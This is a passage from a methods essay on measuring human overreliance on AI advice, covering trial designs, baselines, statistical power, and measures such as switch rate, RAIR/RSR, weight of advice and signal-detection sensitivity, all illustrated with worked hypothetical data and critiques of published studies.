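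The radiologists' results look more like reluctance to revise a diagnosis. Eight radiologists made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and eleven saw the findings at once. When the AI flagged an abnormality, 65% of the diagnoses by those who answered first agreed with it, compared with 71% in the other group. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. With so few radiologists, these differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But those who answered first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they seldom reconsidered.

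Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right. After they saw it and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right. This was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. A second experiment with 260 people and three wrong assessments also found no significant difference.

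Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Most of those who answered incorrectly chose "medium", which didn't match the AI's advice. An experiment that counted only agreement with the AI would have missed most of these errors.

Experienced evaluators may gain more from answering before they see the AI's advice. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate, and better at telling right advice from wrong, than those who saw it alongside the case. The physicians who diagnosed first also examined the clinical information more thoroughly, which fits the idea that working alone helps people notice errors.

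Time pressure may matter too. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), when people had plenty of time, overreliance was similar whether they saw the advice at once or answered first. Under time pressure, overreliance was more common among people who saw the advice at once. Another group alternated between the two orders. Without time pressure, this group overrelied more on its advice-at-once trials than people who had only such trials, so results from a session that mixes formats may not apply to either format used alone.

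These results are too inconsistent to support a standard correction for converting a two-stage rate into a one-stage rate. An experiment meant to predict behaviour in a particular workplace should use that workplace's order. The two-stage trial is better for finding out which people change their minds and when. Recording confidence in the initial answer then helps, because people are more willing to give up a guess. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, and found that higher initial confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

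### Using an unassisted group instead

One-stage trials record no initial answer, so they need an unassisted baseline. When Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong about a meal, 49% of unassisted answers identified the right ingredient, compared with 8% of answers given with ordinary AI advice. The 41-point difference is an estimate of the harm the wrong advice did.

The advised and unassisted groups should differ only in whether they receive advice. In the donation experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the advised group stated a preference before receiving advice, while the unassisted group decided directly. Any difference between the groups' decisions could therefore include the effect of stating a preference.

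When the same people are tested with and without advice, the order of the two conditions can affect the results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked four health claims with an AI's help and then four without it. Accuracy in one group fell from 89% to 69%. The unassisted claims always came last, so the researchers could not separate the effect of losing the AI from fatigue or other order effects. Randomizing the order for each person would have addressed this.

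Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, went a step further and used unassisted groups to estimate how often people had accepted advice they initially disagreed with. For each item with two possible answers, they calculated

acceptance = (share giving the AI's answer with advice − share giving it without advice) / share giving the other answer without advice.

Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer that 40% of people also give without advice. The advice could mislead at most the other 60%. If 58% of people with advice give the AI's answer, the advice has misled an additional 18% out of a possible 60%, an acceptance rate of 30%.

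This calculation assumes that the advice never causes anyone to reject the AI's answer when they would otherwise have chosen it. If the advice causes ten people to choose that answer and ten others to reject it, the estimated acceptance is zero.

Small groups can also inflate the average acceptance rate if negative rates are set to zero. Berger and colleagues did this for each item on which people with advice gave the AI's answer less often than people without it, then averaged across items. One of their datasets had only five answers per item in each condition. Even if advice has no effect, two of five unassisted people and three of five advised people might happen to agree with the AI on one item, which gives an acceptance rate of 33%. If the numbers are reversed on the next item, the negative result becomes zero. The average for the two items is then 17%, although the true rate is zero.

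The researchers also assigned zero when every unassisted person already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average. An experimenter can avoid both distortions by adding up the changes across all items, including negative changes, and dividing by the total possible change.

Where possible, the same people can also answer without AI advice in a separate session. Berger and colleagues reanalysed a colonoscopy study in which 21 doctors diagnosed 504 video clips without the AI's diagnoses, then diagnosed the same clips with them at least two weeks later. The gap should make doctors less committed to their initial answers. However, they may change some diagnoses over two weeks even without advice, and a group that repeats the task unassisted would show how often this happens.

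### How many people the experiment needs

Only the trials with wrong advice measure overreliance, so the number of participants can make an experiment look larger than it is. Suppose 192 people each judge four items, one of which comes with wrong advice. That gives 768 answers but only 192 wrong-advice trials. If the participants are split evenly between two interfaces, each interface has 96 of those trials.

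People are hardest to compare when about half of them follow the wrong advice, because the answers then vary most. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5/96 + 0.5 × 0.5/96) = 0.072.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 is the test's cut-off, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it. The smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is therefore

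2.8 × 0.072 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The experiment would probably detect an interface that reduced agreement with wrong advice from 60% to 40%, but would probably miss one that reduced it from 55% to 45%. Detecting the smaller reduction takes four times as many trials, or nearly 800 people who each see one wrong item.

Showing each person more wrong items is cheaper than recruiting more people, but one person's answers are not independent, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If the same 192 people each see four wrong items, there are 768 wrong-advice trials, which would be enough to detect a ten-point difference if the answers were independent. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the 768 trials are worth only about 480 independent ones (768 divided by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6), and the smallest detectable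 difference rises to 13 points. Fogliato and colleagues had about 25,000 individual diagnoses but only 19 radiologists, and they estimated their chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI at about 60%.

A study's stated power may also apply to a measure other than overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that it could reliably detect a difference of 5.9 points in overall accuracy between two groups of 60 people. Each person judged 16 cars, but the AI was wrong on only about four. By the calculation above, the detectable difference in following wrong advice was about 13 points, even if answers were independent. The eight-point rise in following wrong advice between two of the study's conditions was therefore too small to detect reliably.

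Reusing items creates a similar dependence. As with the emissions tables, adding people does not make up for having few planted errors. If two conditions use different items, one unusually convincing error can look like an effect of the condition. A mixed-effects model deals with both kinds of dependence by giving each person and each item its own adjustment:

log-odds of following wrong advice = average + effect of condition + person + item.

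The person term represents how readily someone follows wrong advice, and the item term represents how convincing a particular error is. The model estimates how much both vary and widens the uncertainty around the condition's effect to account for it. If an interface may help with some errors more than others, the model should also let the condition's effect vary by item. With only a few items, the model cannot estimate this variation well, so the experimenter needs more errors as well as more people.

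In the model of the car-price experiment, accuracy varied widely between cars but hardly at all between people. If people typically judged one car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right about 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder and 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier. Some of this variation must exist because the AI was wrong about some of the cars.

People may have relied on the AI to different degrees even though the model showed almost no differences between them. The model predicted whether an answer was correct, and someone who follows the AI readily gains accuracy when it is right and loses accuracy when it is wrong, so the two effects can offset each other. To measure how much people differ in overreliance, the model has to predict whether they follow the advice, with separate person terms for right and wrong advice.

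## Calculating agreement, switching and harm

After a two-stage trial, the experimenter knows the evaluator's first answer, the AI's advice, the evaluator's final answer and the correct answer. Researchers calculate several measures from these four facts and have used the term "overreliance" for more than one.

A hypothetical experiment shows how much the measures can differ. Evaluators complete 200 trials, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 150 of them. Nobody changes an answer that already matches the advice.

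| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Switch to the AI's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (150 trials) | 90 | 60 | 42 of the 60 | 132 |
| **Advice is wrong** (50 trials) | 30 | 20 | 12 of the 30 | 18 |

The evaluators disagree with the AI at first on 90 trials: 60 where the AI is right and 30 where it is wrong. The main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
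|---|---|---|
| Agreement when wrong | final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong-advice trials | 32/50 = 64% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer / trials with initial disagreement | 54/90 = 60% |
| RAIR (relative AI reliance) | switches to right advice / right-advice trials with a wrong first answer | 42/60 = 70% |
| RSR (relative self-reliance) | right answers kept / wrong-advice trials with a right first answer | 18/30 = 60% |
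| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers after initial disagreement / trials with initial disagreement | 60/90 = 67% |
| Loss on wrong-advice items | accuracy without advice − accuracy with advice | 60% − 36% = 24 points |

The last row uses the evaluators' first answers as the unassisted baseline.

### Agreement and switching

Agreement when wrong can be calculated without a first answer, so it also works for one-stage trials. Some papers report the override rate instead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they followed it 60.0% and 62.3% of the time.

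In the invented data, 20 of the 32 final answers that match the wrong advice were already wrong before the evaluators saw the advice, so the agreement rate would have been 40% even if they had never looked at it.

The switch rate leaves those 20 trials out. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) recorded both agreement and switching, and treated switching as the stricter measure of trust. But the switch rate ignores whether the advice was right. In the invented data, the 60% switch rate combines 42 switches that corrected an error with 12 that introduced one.

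In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in two batches of six, with wrong advice on two questions in each batch. On average, people's final answers agreed with the AI's 66.5% of the time, but people switched to its answer in only 45.3% of the cases where they had initially disagreed. A report could use either figure to describe how much people rely on AI.

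People can agree with an AI and switch to its answers about equally often but get very different results. After the first batch in the same experiment, some people guessed their own score correctly and others guessed too low. The two groups had similar rates of agreement (69% and 70%) and switching (53% and 50%). But the people who guessed too low kept 67% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 41% in the other group, and their final accuracy was 72% instead of 61%. This is not good evidence that modesty protects people from bad advice, because people with high scores have more room to guess too low.

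### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people's initial errors that they correct when the AI gives the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their initial right answers that they keep when the AI gives a wrong one. A perfect evaluator scores 100% on both.

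Both measures exclude trials on which the evaluator and the AI agree at first. If the evaluator's first answer, the AI's advice and the evaluator's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the evaluator relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for recording first answers, which is that it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person could not have solved the problem anyway.

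In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, half of them with wrong AI advice. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlights | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

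People in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment seem to have switched answers rarely, whatever the quality of the advice. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but a high RSR is not evidence of good judgment unless RAIR is high too.

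The researchers also conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would have lowered RSR significantly. But RSR did fall slightly, and the uncertainty is large enough to allow a fall of about ten points, similar in size to the nine-point rise in RAIR.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with example cases raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Looking at RAIR alone would therefore lead to the opposite recommendation about using examples from looking at RSR alone.

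RAIR also covers only the items a person initially got wrong, while RSR covers only those they initially got right. People are often more confident about the items they got right, so they may keep those answers without noticing anything wrong with the advice. Distinguishing good judgment from a general readiness to switch requires further analysis, such as signal detection.

When there are more than two options, the evaluator and the AI can start with different wrong answers. If the evaluator then adopts the AI's answer, the trial counts towards the switch rate but not towards RAIR or RSR. It also counts as a wrong final answer in accuracy after initial disagreement.

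Having few trials is a particular problem for RSR, because it uses only the wrong-advice trials that a person first got right. He et al. calculated it for each person from at most two trials per batch. Someone who got both questions wrong at first has no RSR, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle such cases.

Researchers must also choose between pooling everyone's trials and averaging each person's rate. Suppose Anna is initially right on five items with wrong advice and keeps all five answers, while Ben is initially right on one and changes his answer. The pooled RSR is 5/6, or 83%, but the average of their two rates is 50%.

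### Harm and final accuracy

Loss against the unassisted baseline is the most direct measure of harm. In the invented data, wrong advice lowers accuracy on its 50 items from 60% to 36%, a loss of 24 points. Right advice raises accuracy on the other 150 items from 60% to 88%, a gain of 28 points. Because three quarters of the advice is right, the overall change is

0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 24 = 15 points,

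which takes accuracy from 60% to 75%. If people kept responding in the same way, the advice would reduce their overall accuracy only if it were wrong more than 54% of the time.

The evaluators' accuracy of 75% equals the AI's, so they would have done equally well by always following its advice. They caught 18 of its errors but rejected its advice on 18 trials where it was right.

Accuracy after initial disagreement has the same weakness. The evaluators were right on 67% of these trials, but the AI was right on 60 of the 90, so evaluators who always switched to the AI's answer would also have scored 67%.

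Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if people with advice are more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone. The evaluators in the invented experiment don't meet this standard because they are only as accurate as the AI.

Whether a group does better than the AI also depends on how many errors the experimenter includes. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was right on only half of the reviews that people saw, so the group with highlights scored higher, at 56.3%. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, as the underlying model normally was, the group would almost certainly have done worse than the AI, because people who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's right advice only 39% of the time.

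Accuracy can miss some forms of harm. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), some participants could request AI advice on six questions. When nothing was at stake, those with access to advice were 17.6 points less accurate than those without it and 15.9 points less likely to withhold judgment. If both figures cover all the questions, wrong answers rose by about 34 points, nearly twice the loss in accuracy. The distinction between wrong and withheld answers matters in oversight because a rater who admits to being unsure can pass the item to someone else.

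Another hidden harm can occur on the 20 invented trials where the AI repeats the evaluator's mistake. These trials don't add to the loss because the answer was already wrong, but the AI's agreement may make the evaluator more confident and less likely to check again. Experimenters can look for this by recording confidence before and after the advice.

### Three values for overreliance

The invented data give at least three defensible values for overreliance. Overreliance is 64% if it means agreeing with wrong advice, 40% (12 of 30) if it means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and 24 percentage points if it means lost accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the first definition.

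Nobody can convert one value into another without knowing how often people were right before they saw the advice. For questions with two options, where nobody abandons an answer that matches the advice, the relationship is:

agreement when wrong = (1 − a) + a × s

loss = a × s

Here *a* is accuracy without advice on the wrong-advice items, and *s* is the share of right first answers that people give up, or 1 − RSR. The next table keeps *s* at 40% and varies only the difficulty of the items:

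| Right without advice | Right answers given up | Agreement when wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 88% | 8 points |
| 60% | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| 90% | 40% | 46% | 36 points |

People resist wrong advice equally well in every row, but as the items get easier, agreement when the advice is wrong nearly halves and the loss more than quadruples. A researcher comparing the first and last rows would conclude that the hard items produced more overreliance if they measured it by agreement, but that the easy items did if they measured it by loss.

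The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported different measures. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 reported an overreliance rate, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Underreliance, overall agreement and switching each appeared in eight, and accuracy after initial disagreement appeared in five. According to the review's list, only one experiment reported both an overreliance rate and RSR. Twelve reported only the overreliance rate, eight reported only RSR, and one reported neither.

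The review's appendix defines overreliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. That gives a fourth value for the invented data, 12/90 or 13%. The denominator includes the 60 disagreements on which the AI was right, so adding more trials with right advice would lower the rate even if people handled wrong advice no better. The appendix also misprints the formulas for RSR and weight of advice, so researchers should take those from the original papers.

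The schemes can also give the same trial conflicting labels. A trial in which someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to correct advice counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional scheme, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the review's third scheme, which concerns the dominance of technology over its users.

The simplest remedy is to publish the counts in a table like the one for the 200 trials, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need and compare the experiment with others.

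### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, this measure separates people who moved towards a model's prediction from people whose own estimate was already close to it.

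Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets such weights by assuming that people combine two estimates according to how precise they think each one is. Under that assumption, a weight of *w* means that they consider the advice *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. With a weight of 0.25, they consider it a third as precise. For honest advice that is independent of the first estimate, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 as generally rational.

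The weight-of-advice formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who moves from 150 to 153 after receiving the advice 151 gets a weight of 3. Researchers can avoid the division by fitting a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice.

The average weight people give to advice can also differ from the weight any individual gave it. If half the people adopt the advice and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, although no one compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising separately. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) likewise separates whether people changed their answer from how far they moved.

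The size of a planted error also matters. Earlier studies found that people give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate, although *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* questions whether those studies could establish a steady decline. More distant advice can still do more damage, even at a lower weight. Someone who gives a weight of 0.3 to advice 10 units away shifts their estimate by 3 units, while someone who gives 0.15 to advice 100 units away shifts theirs by 15.

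Moving towards wrong advice can improve an estimate. Suppose the true value is 150, the first estimate is 130 and the planted advice is 180. A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 ends at 155, and their error falls from 20 to 5. Weight of advice measures influence, so an experiment on harm must also report how much the error changed.

### Probabilities

Some experiments ask for a probability, such as how likely it is that a claim is true. A person can then become less certain without changing sides, which a switch rate would miss. Researchers can measure the movement in log-odds:

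change = ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the probability before the advice and p₂ the probability after it. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If an AI is right 75% of the time, for true and false claims alike, its verdict should shift the log-odds by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

Suppose an evaluator is 60% sure that a claim is true, the AI calls it false, and the evaluator drops to 40%. The evaluator's log-odds fall by 0.81, which is 74% of the 1.10 drop that the evidence in the AI's verdict supports. The full drop would have left the evaluator at 33%. This calculation assumes that the AI's verdict is independent of what the evaluator already knows.

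In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people moved their beliefs toward AI recommendations but gave those recommendations too little weight. This fits people's tendency to discount human advice.

Estimating such weights from people's choices is harder. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's credibility signal and other people's judgments. The estimated weights on the AI signal were 0.47 and 0.42 in two conditions, but their absolute size means little because someone who gives the AI little weight can look the same as someone who answers erratically. The researchers prefer a ratio that avoids this problem. By one set of estimates, an AI signal had as much influence as 6.1 human judgments in one condition and 3.5 in the other.

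Log-odds also give great weight to changes near certainty. A move from 95% to 99% counts as much as a move from 50% to 84%. An answer of 0 or 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a less extreme value. Replacing 100% with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.9. A few very confident people can therefore strongly affect the average. Reporting results with more than one replacement value would show whether this has happened.

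### Longer AI answers

All of these measures require an answer that the experimenter can compare with the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept one claim in a chatbot's reply and reject another. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's answer, for example by counting the edits between the two. But a user could rewrite nearly everything and keep the one false claim. Experimenters who planted that claim can learn more by recording whether it appears in the final answer, and how often people make the same claim without the AI.

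## Separating discernment from general willingness to agree

Suppose experimenters repeat the 200 hypothetical trials with an on-screen warning that the AI can be wrong. Evaluators now give up only 6 of their 30 right answers for wrong advice, instead of 12, and agreement with wrong advice falls from 64% to 52%. The warning may have made evaluators better at spotting wrong advice, or it may have made them warier of all advice, in which case they will also reject correct advice that they used to accept.

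| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 42 of 60 | 12 of 30 | 75% |
| **The warning makes evaluators warier** | 28 of 60 | 6 of 30 | 71% |
| **The warning helps evaluators spot errors** | 42 of 60 | 6 of 30 | 78% |

Evaluators who are generally reluctant to accept AI advice can do as well on wrong advice as those who are better at telling right advice from wrong, so an experiment that reported only the wrong-advice trials could not distinguish the two groups.

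General wariness seems to explain the results of a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. In each two-stage trial, the freelancers could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They all knew that a personnel specialist would see their accuracy and help decide whether to rehire them. Some also knew that the specialist would see how often they had switched. These workers switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%.

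To check whether the workers whose switching was visible had become more selective, Almog took the data from the other workers and cancelled 14% of their switches at random. The advice raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points in this simulation and by 20.3 points for the workers whose switching was visible, so those workers had been about as unselective in turning down the extra advice as if they had done it at random.

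### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. Applied to AI advice, it assumes that the evaluator finds each piece of advice convincing to some degree. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some correct advice. The evaluator accepts any advice that is more convincing than a certain threshold.

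Two numbers describe such an evaluator. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average right advice and the average wrong advice, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

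d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice the evaluator accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Without the warning, evaluators in the invented data accept right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time when they initially disagree with it. The z-values are 0.524 and −0.253, which gives

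d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 = 0.78

c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14.

A d′ of zero would mean that evaluators accept right and wrong advice equally often. With a d′ of 0.78, an evaluator who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would find the right one more convincing 71% of the time, compared with 92% for a d′ of 2. A negative c means that the threshold is below the midpoint, so the evaluator leans towards accepting advice, though only slightly at −0.14.

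Together, d′ and c distinguish two possible effects of the warning. If it only makes evaluators warier, d′ hardly changes (0.76) and c rises to 0.46. If it helps them spot errors, d′ rises to 1.37 and c rises to 0.16. In the second case, c rises even though evaluators accept right advice as often as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for right and wrong advice, and that midpoint has moved.

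Berger and colleagues calculate both numbers only from trials with initial disagreement. On those trials, H is RAIR and F is 1 − RSR. Across all 200 trials without the warning, the acceptance rates are 88% for right advice and 64% for wrong advice, d′ is 0.82 and c is −0.77. The evaluators appear much more compliant here only because the calculation includes 110 trials on which they agreed with the AI before seeing its answer. Even people who never saw the advice would have a d′ of 0.51, since their own answers match right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. Researchers running a one-stage experiment have to use all trials, so they should compare its d′ with that of an unassisted group.

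Even with initial agreement left out, a positive d′ shows only that people know when to switch, not that they examined the advice. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so someone who gives up uncertain answers without examining the advice will still have a positive d′. Comparing trials on which people were equally confident at first would help show whether the advice itself made a difference.

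Estimating both numbers also takes many trials. If someone rejects all three pieces of wrong advice, F is zero and d′ is infinite. A common correction is to add half a trial to the number accepted and one to the total, but with only three trials the result depends heavily on this correction. Pooling responses across people avoids this problem but can understate their sensitivity. Suppose one person accepts 90% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice, and another accepts 47% and 20%. Each has a d′ of about 0.78, but the d′ calculated from their average rates is only 0.62.

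Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to accept either.

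The researchers compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, also working alone, settles any disagreement. The procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice. The researchers attribute this to both poor discrimination and too little use of advice, but their averages point mainly to too little use. The people settling disagreements sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. They were hardly better than people given advice at telling when the AI was right, but they sided with it far more often, and it was right in most of the disagreements. These averages are only a rough guide, though, because the tasks were so different.

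### How accurate people can be at a given rate of following

In a two-choice task, simple arithmetic limits how accurate people can be if they follow a given share of the advice. Let p be the AI's accuracy, o the share of all trials on which people override it, and x the share of all trials on which they override wrong advice. The remaining overrides, o − x, reject right advice. A final answer is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so

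accuracy = [p − (o − x)] + x = p + 2x − o.

In the 200 trials without the warning, final answers differ from the AI's on 36 trials (18%), and the AI is wrong on half of these. Overriding therefore corrects an error on 9% of trials and introduces one on another 9%, so accuracy stays at the AI's 75%. Overriding improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of the overrides reject wrong advice.

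The lowest accuracy occurs when people override right advice first, and the highest when they override wrong advice first. For small values of o, the range therefore runs from p − o to p + o. Once people have overridden all the wrong advice, every further override costs accuracy, and the maximum becomes 2 − p − o. If they override more often than the AI is right, some overrides must land on wrong advice, and the minimum becomes o − p. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, this gives:

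| Advice followed | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy with random overrides | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On a graph with the rate at which evaluators follow the AI's advice on the horizontal axis and their final accuracy on the vertical axis, the possible results fill a tilted rectangle. Its top corner is at 75% following and 100% accuracy, and its bottom corner is at 25% following and 0% accuracy. Evaluators who override the advice at random fall along a straight line across the rectangle, where accuracy rises by five points for every ten points of extra following. Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that this gain requires no ability to recognise errors.

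Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe the same kind of accuracy range for an AI that is right 66.7% of the time. For people who follow 90% of its advice, they give a range of 43.3% to 77.7%. This must be an error, because overriding 10% of the advice can change accuracy by at most ten percentage points in either direction, so the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%. Their range for people who follow 66.7% of the advice, 33.3% to 100%, is correct.

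They also expected people's actual accuracy to lie near the middle of the range. When people follow 90% of the advice, the middle is 66.7%, the same as the AI's own accuracy. People reach it only if half their overrides reject wrong advice. Overriding at random would give 63.3%, so reaching the middle requires some discernment.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* for reporting reliance and accuracy together, because very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Suppose two new interfaces both raise accuracy from 75% to 80% with the same AI. With the first, people override 10% of the advice, and three quarters of those overrides reject wrong advice. With the second, they override 25%, and three fifths of those overrides reject wrong advice. People follow 70% of the wrong advice with the first interface and 40% with the second.

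The rectangle shows everything that is arithmetically possible, but a person with a given level of discernment can reach only part of it. If the evaluators in the invented data keep a d′ of about 0.78 and only change their threshold, they move along a reliance curve of final accuracy against following:

| Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Advice followed on all trials | Final accuracy |
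|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 55% | 60% |
| 28 of 60 | 6 of 30 | 72% | 71% |
| 42 of 60 | 12 of 30 | 82% | 75% |
| 54 of 60 | 21 of 30 | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 75% |

The curve climbs steeply, levels off and then dips slightly. Almog derives the same kind of curve from a model of a worker who decides when to adopt an AI's answer. Better discernment would raise the middle of the curve but not its ends, because someone who never or always switches isn't using any discernment.

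### When it is rational to follow wrong advice

At the peak of that curve, evaluators give up 70% of their right answers when the advice is wrong. They are badly overreliant by the measures in the previous section, even though they could not be more accurate without better discernment.

In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is lower than the AI's chance of being right. Suppose an evaluator is 60% sure of each answer and the AI is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI will be right on 30 of 100 two-choice items (0.75 × 0.40), and only the evaluator will be right on 15 (0.25 × 0.60). Always switching therefore gains 30 right answers and loses 15. To keep the gains and avoid the losses, the evaluator needs some way to tell the two kinds of item apart.

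Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, cite Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether following it could be expected to give the better result. The evaluator here overrelies 15 times by the outcome-graded standard and never by the strategy-graded one.

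Experiments with planted errors usually grade evaluators on whether they accept the error. This is fair if they could have found it by checking, as in the emissions tables, where the correct figure was on the screen. If they had no way to detect the error, frequent agreement may only show that they sensibly trusted a source that was usually right.

Whether it is better to switch to the AI's answer also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the AI is right in two of every three disagreements. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, then on average, always switching does as much harm as never switching. If it does ten times as much harm, as it might when a reviewer approves a dangerous action, the evaluator should keep their own answer unless they have good evidence for the AI's.

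### Splitting the loss

Guo and colleagues use this reasoning to find out why people with AI advice fall short of the best possible result. Their method treats the final decision as a choice between the person's initial answer and the AI's recommendation, and compares people's choices with those an ideal decision-maker would have made. The 200 trials without the warning are an example.

The reliance level is another name for the switch rate, here 60%.

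The rational baseline is the score from always using the better of the two sources. Here the better source is the AI, so the baseline is 75%.

The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the item and both answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. In the best case, the information always reveals which answer is right, so the decision-maker fails only on the 20 trials where the evaluator and the AI are both wrong, and scores 90%. Combining the two sources can therefore add at most 15 points to the baseline.

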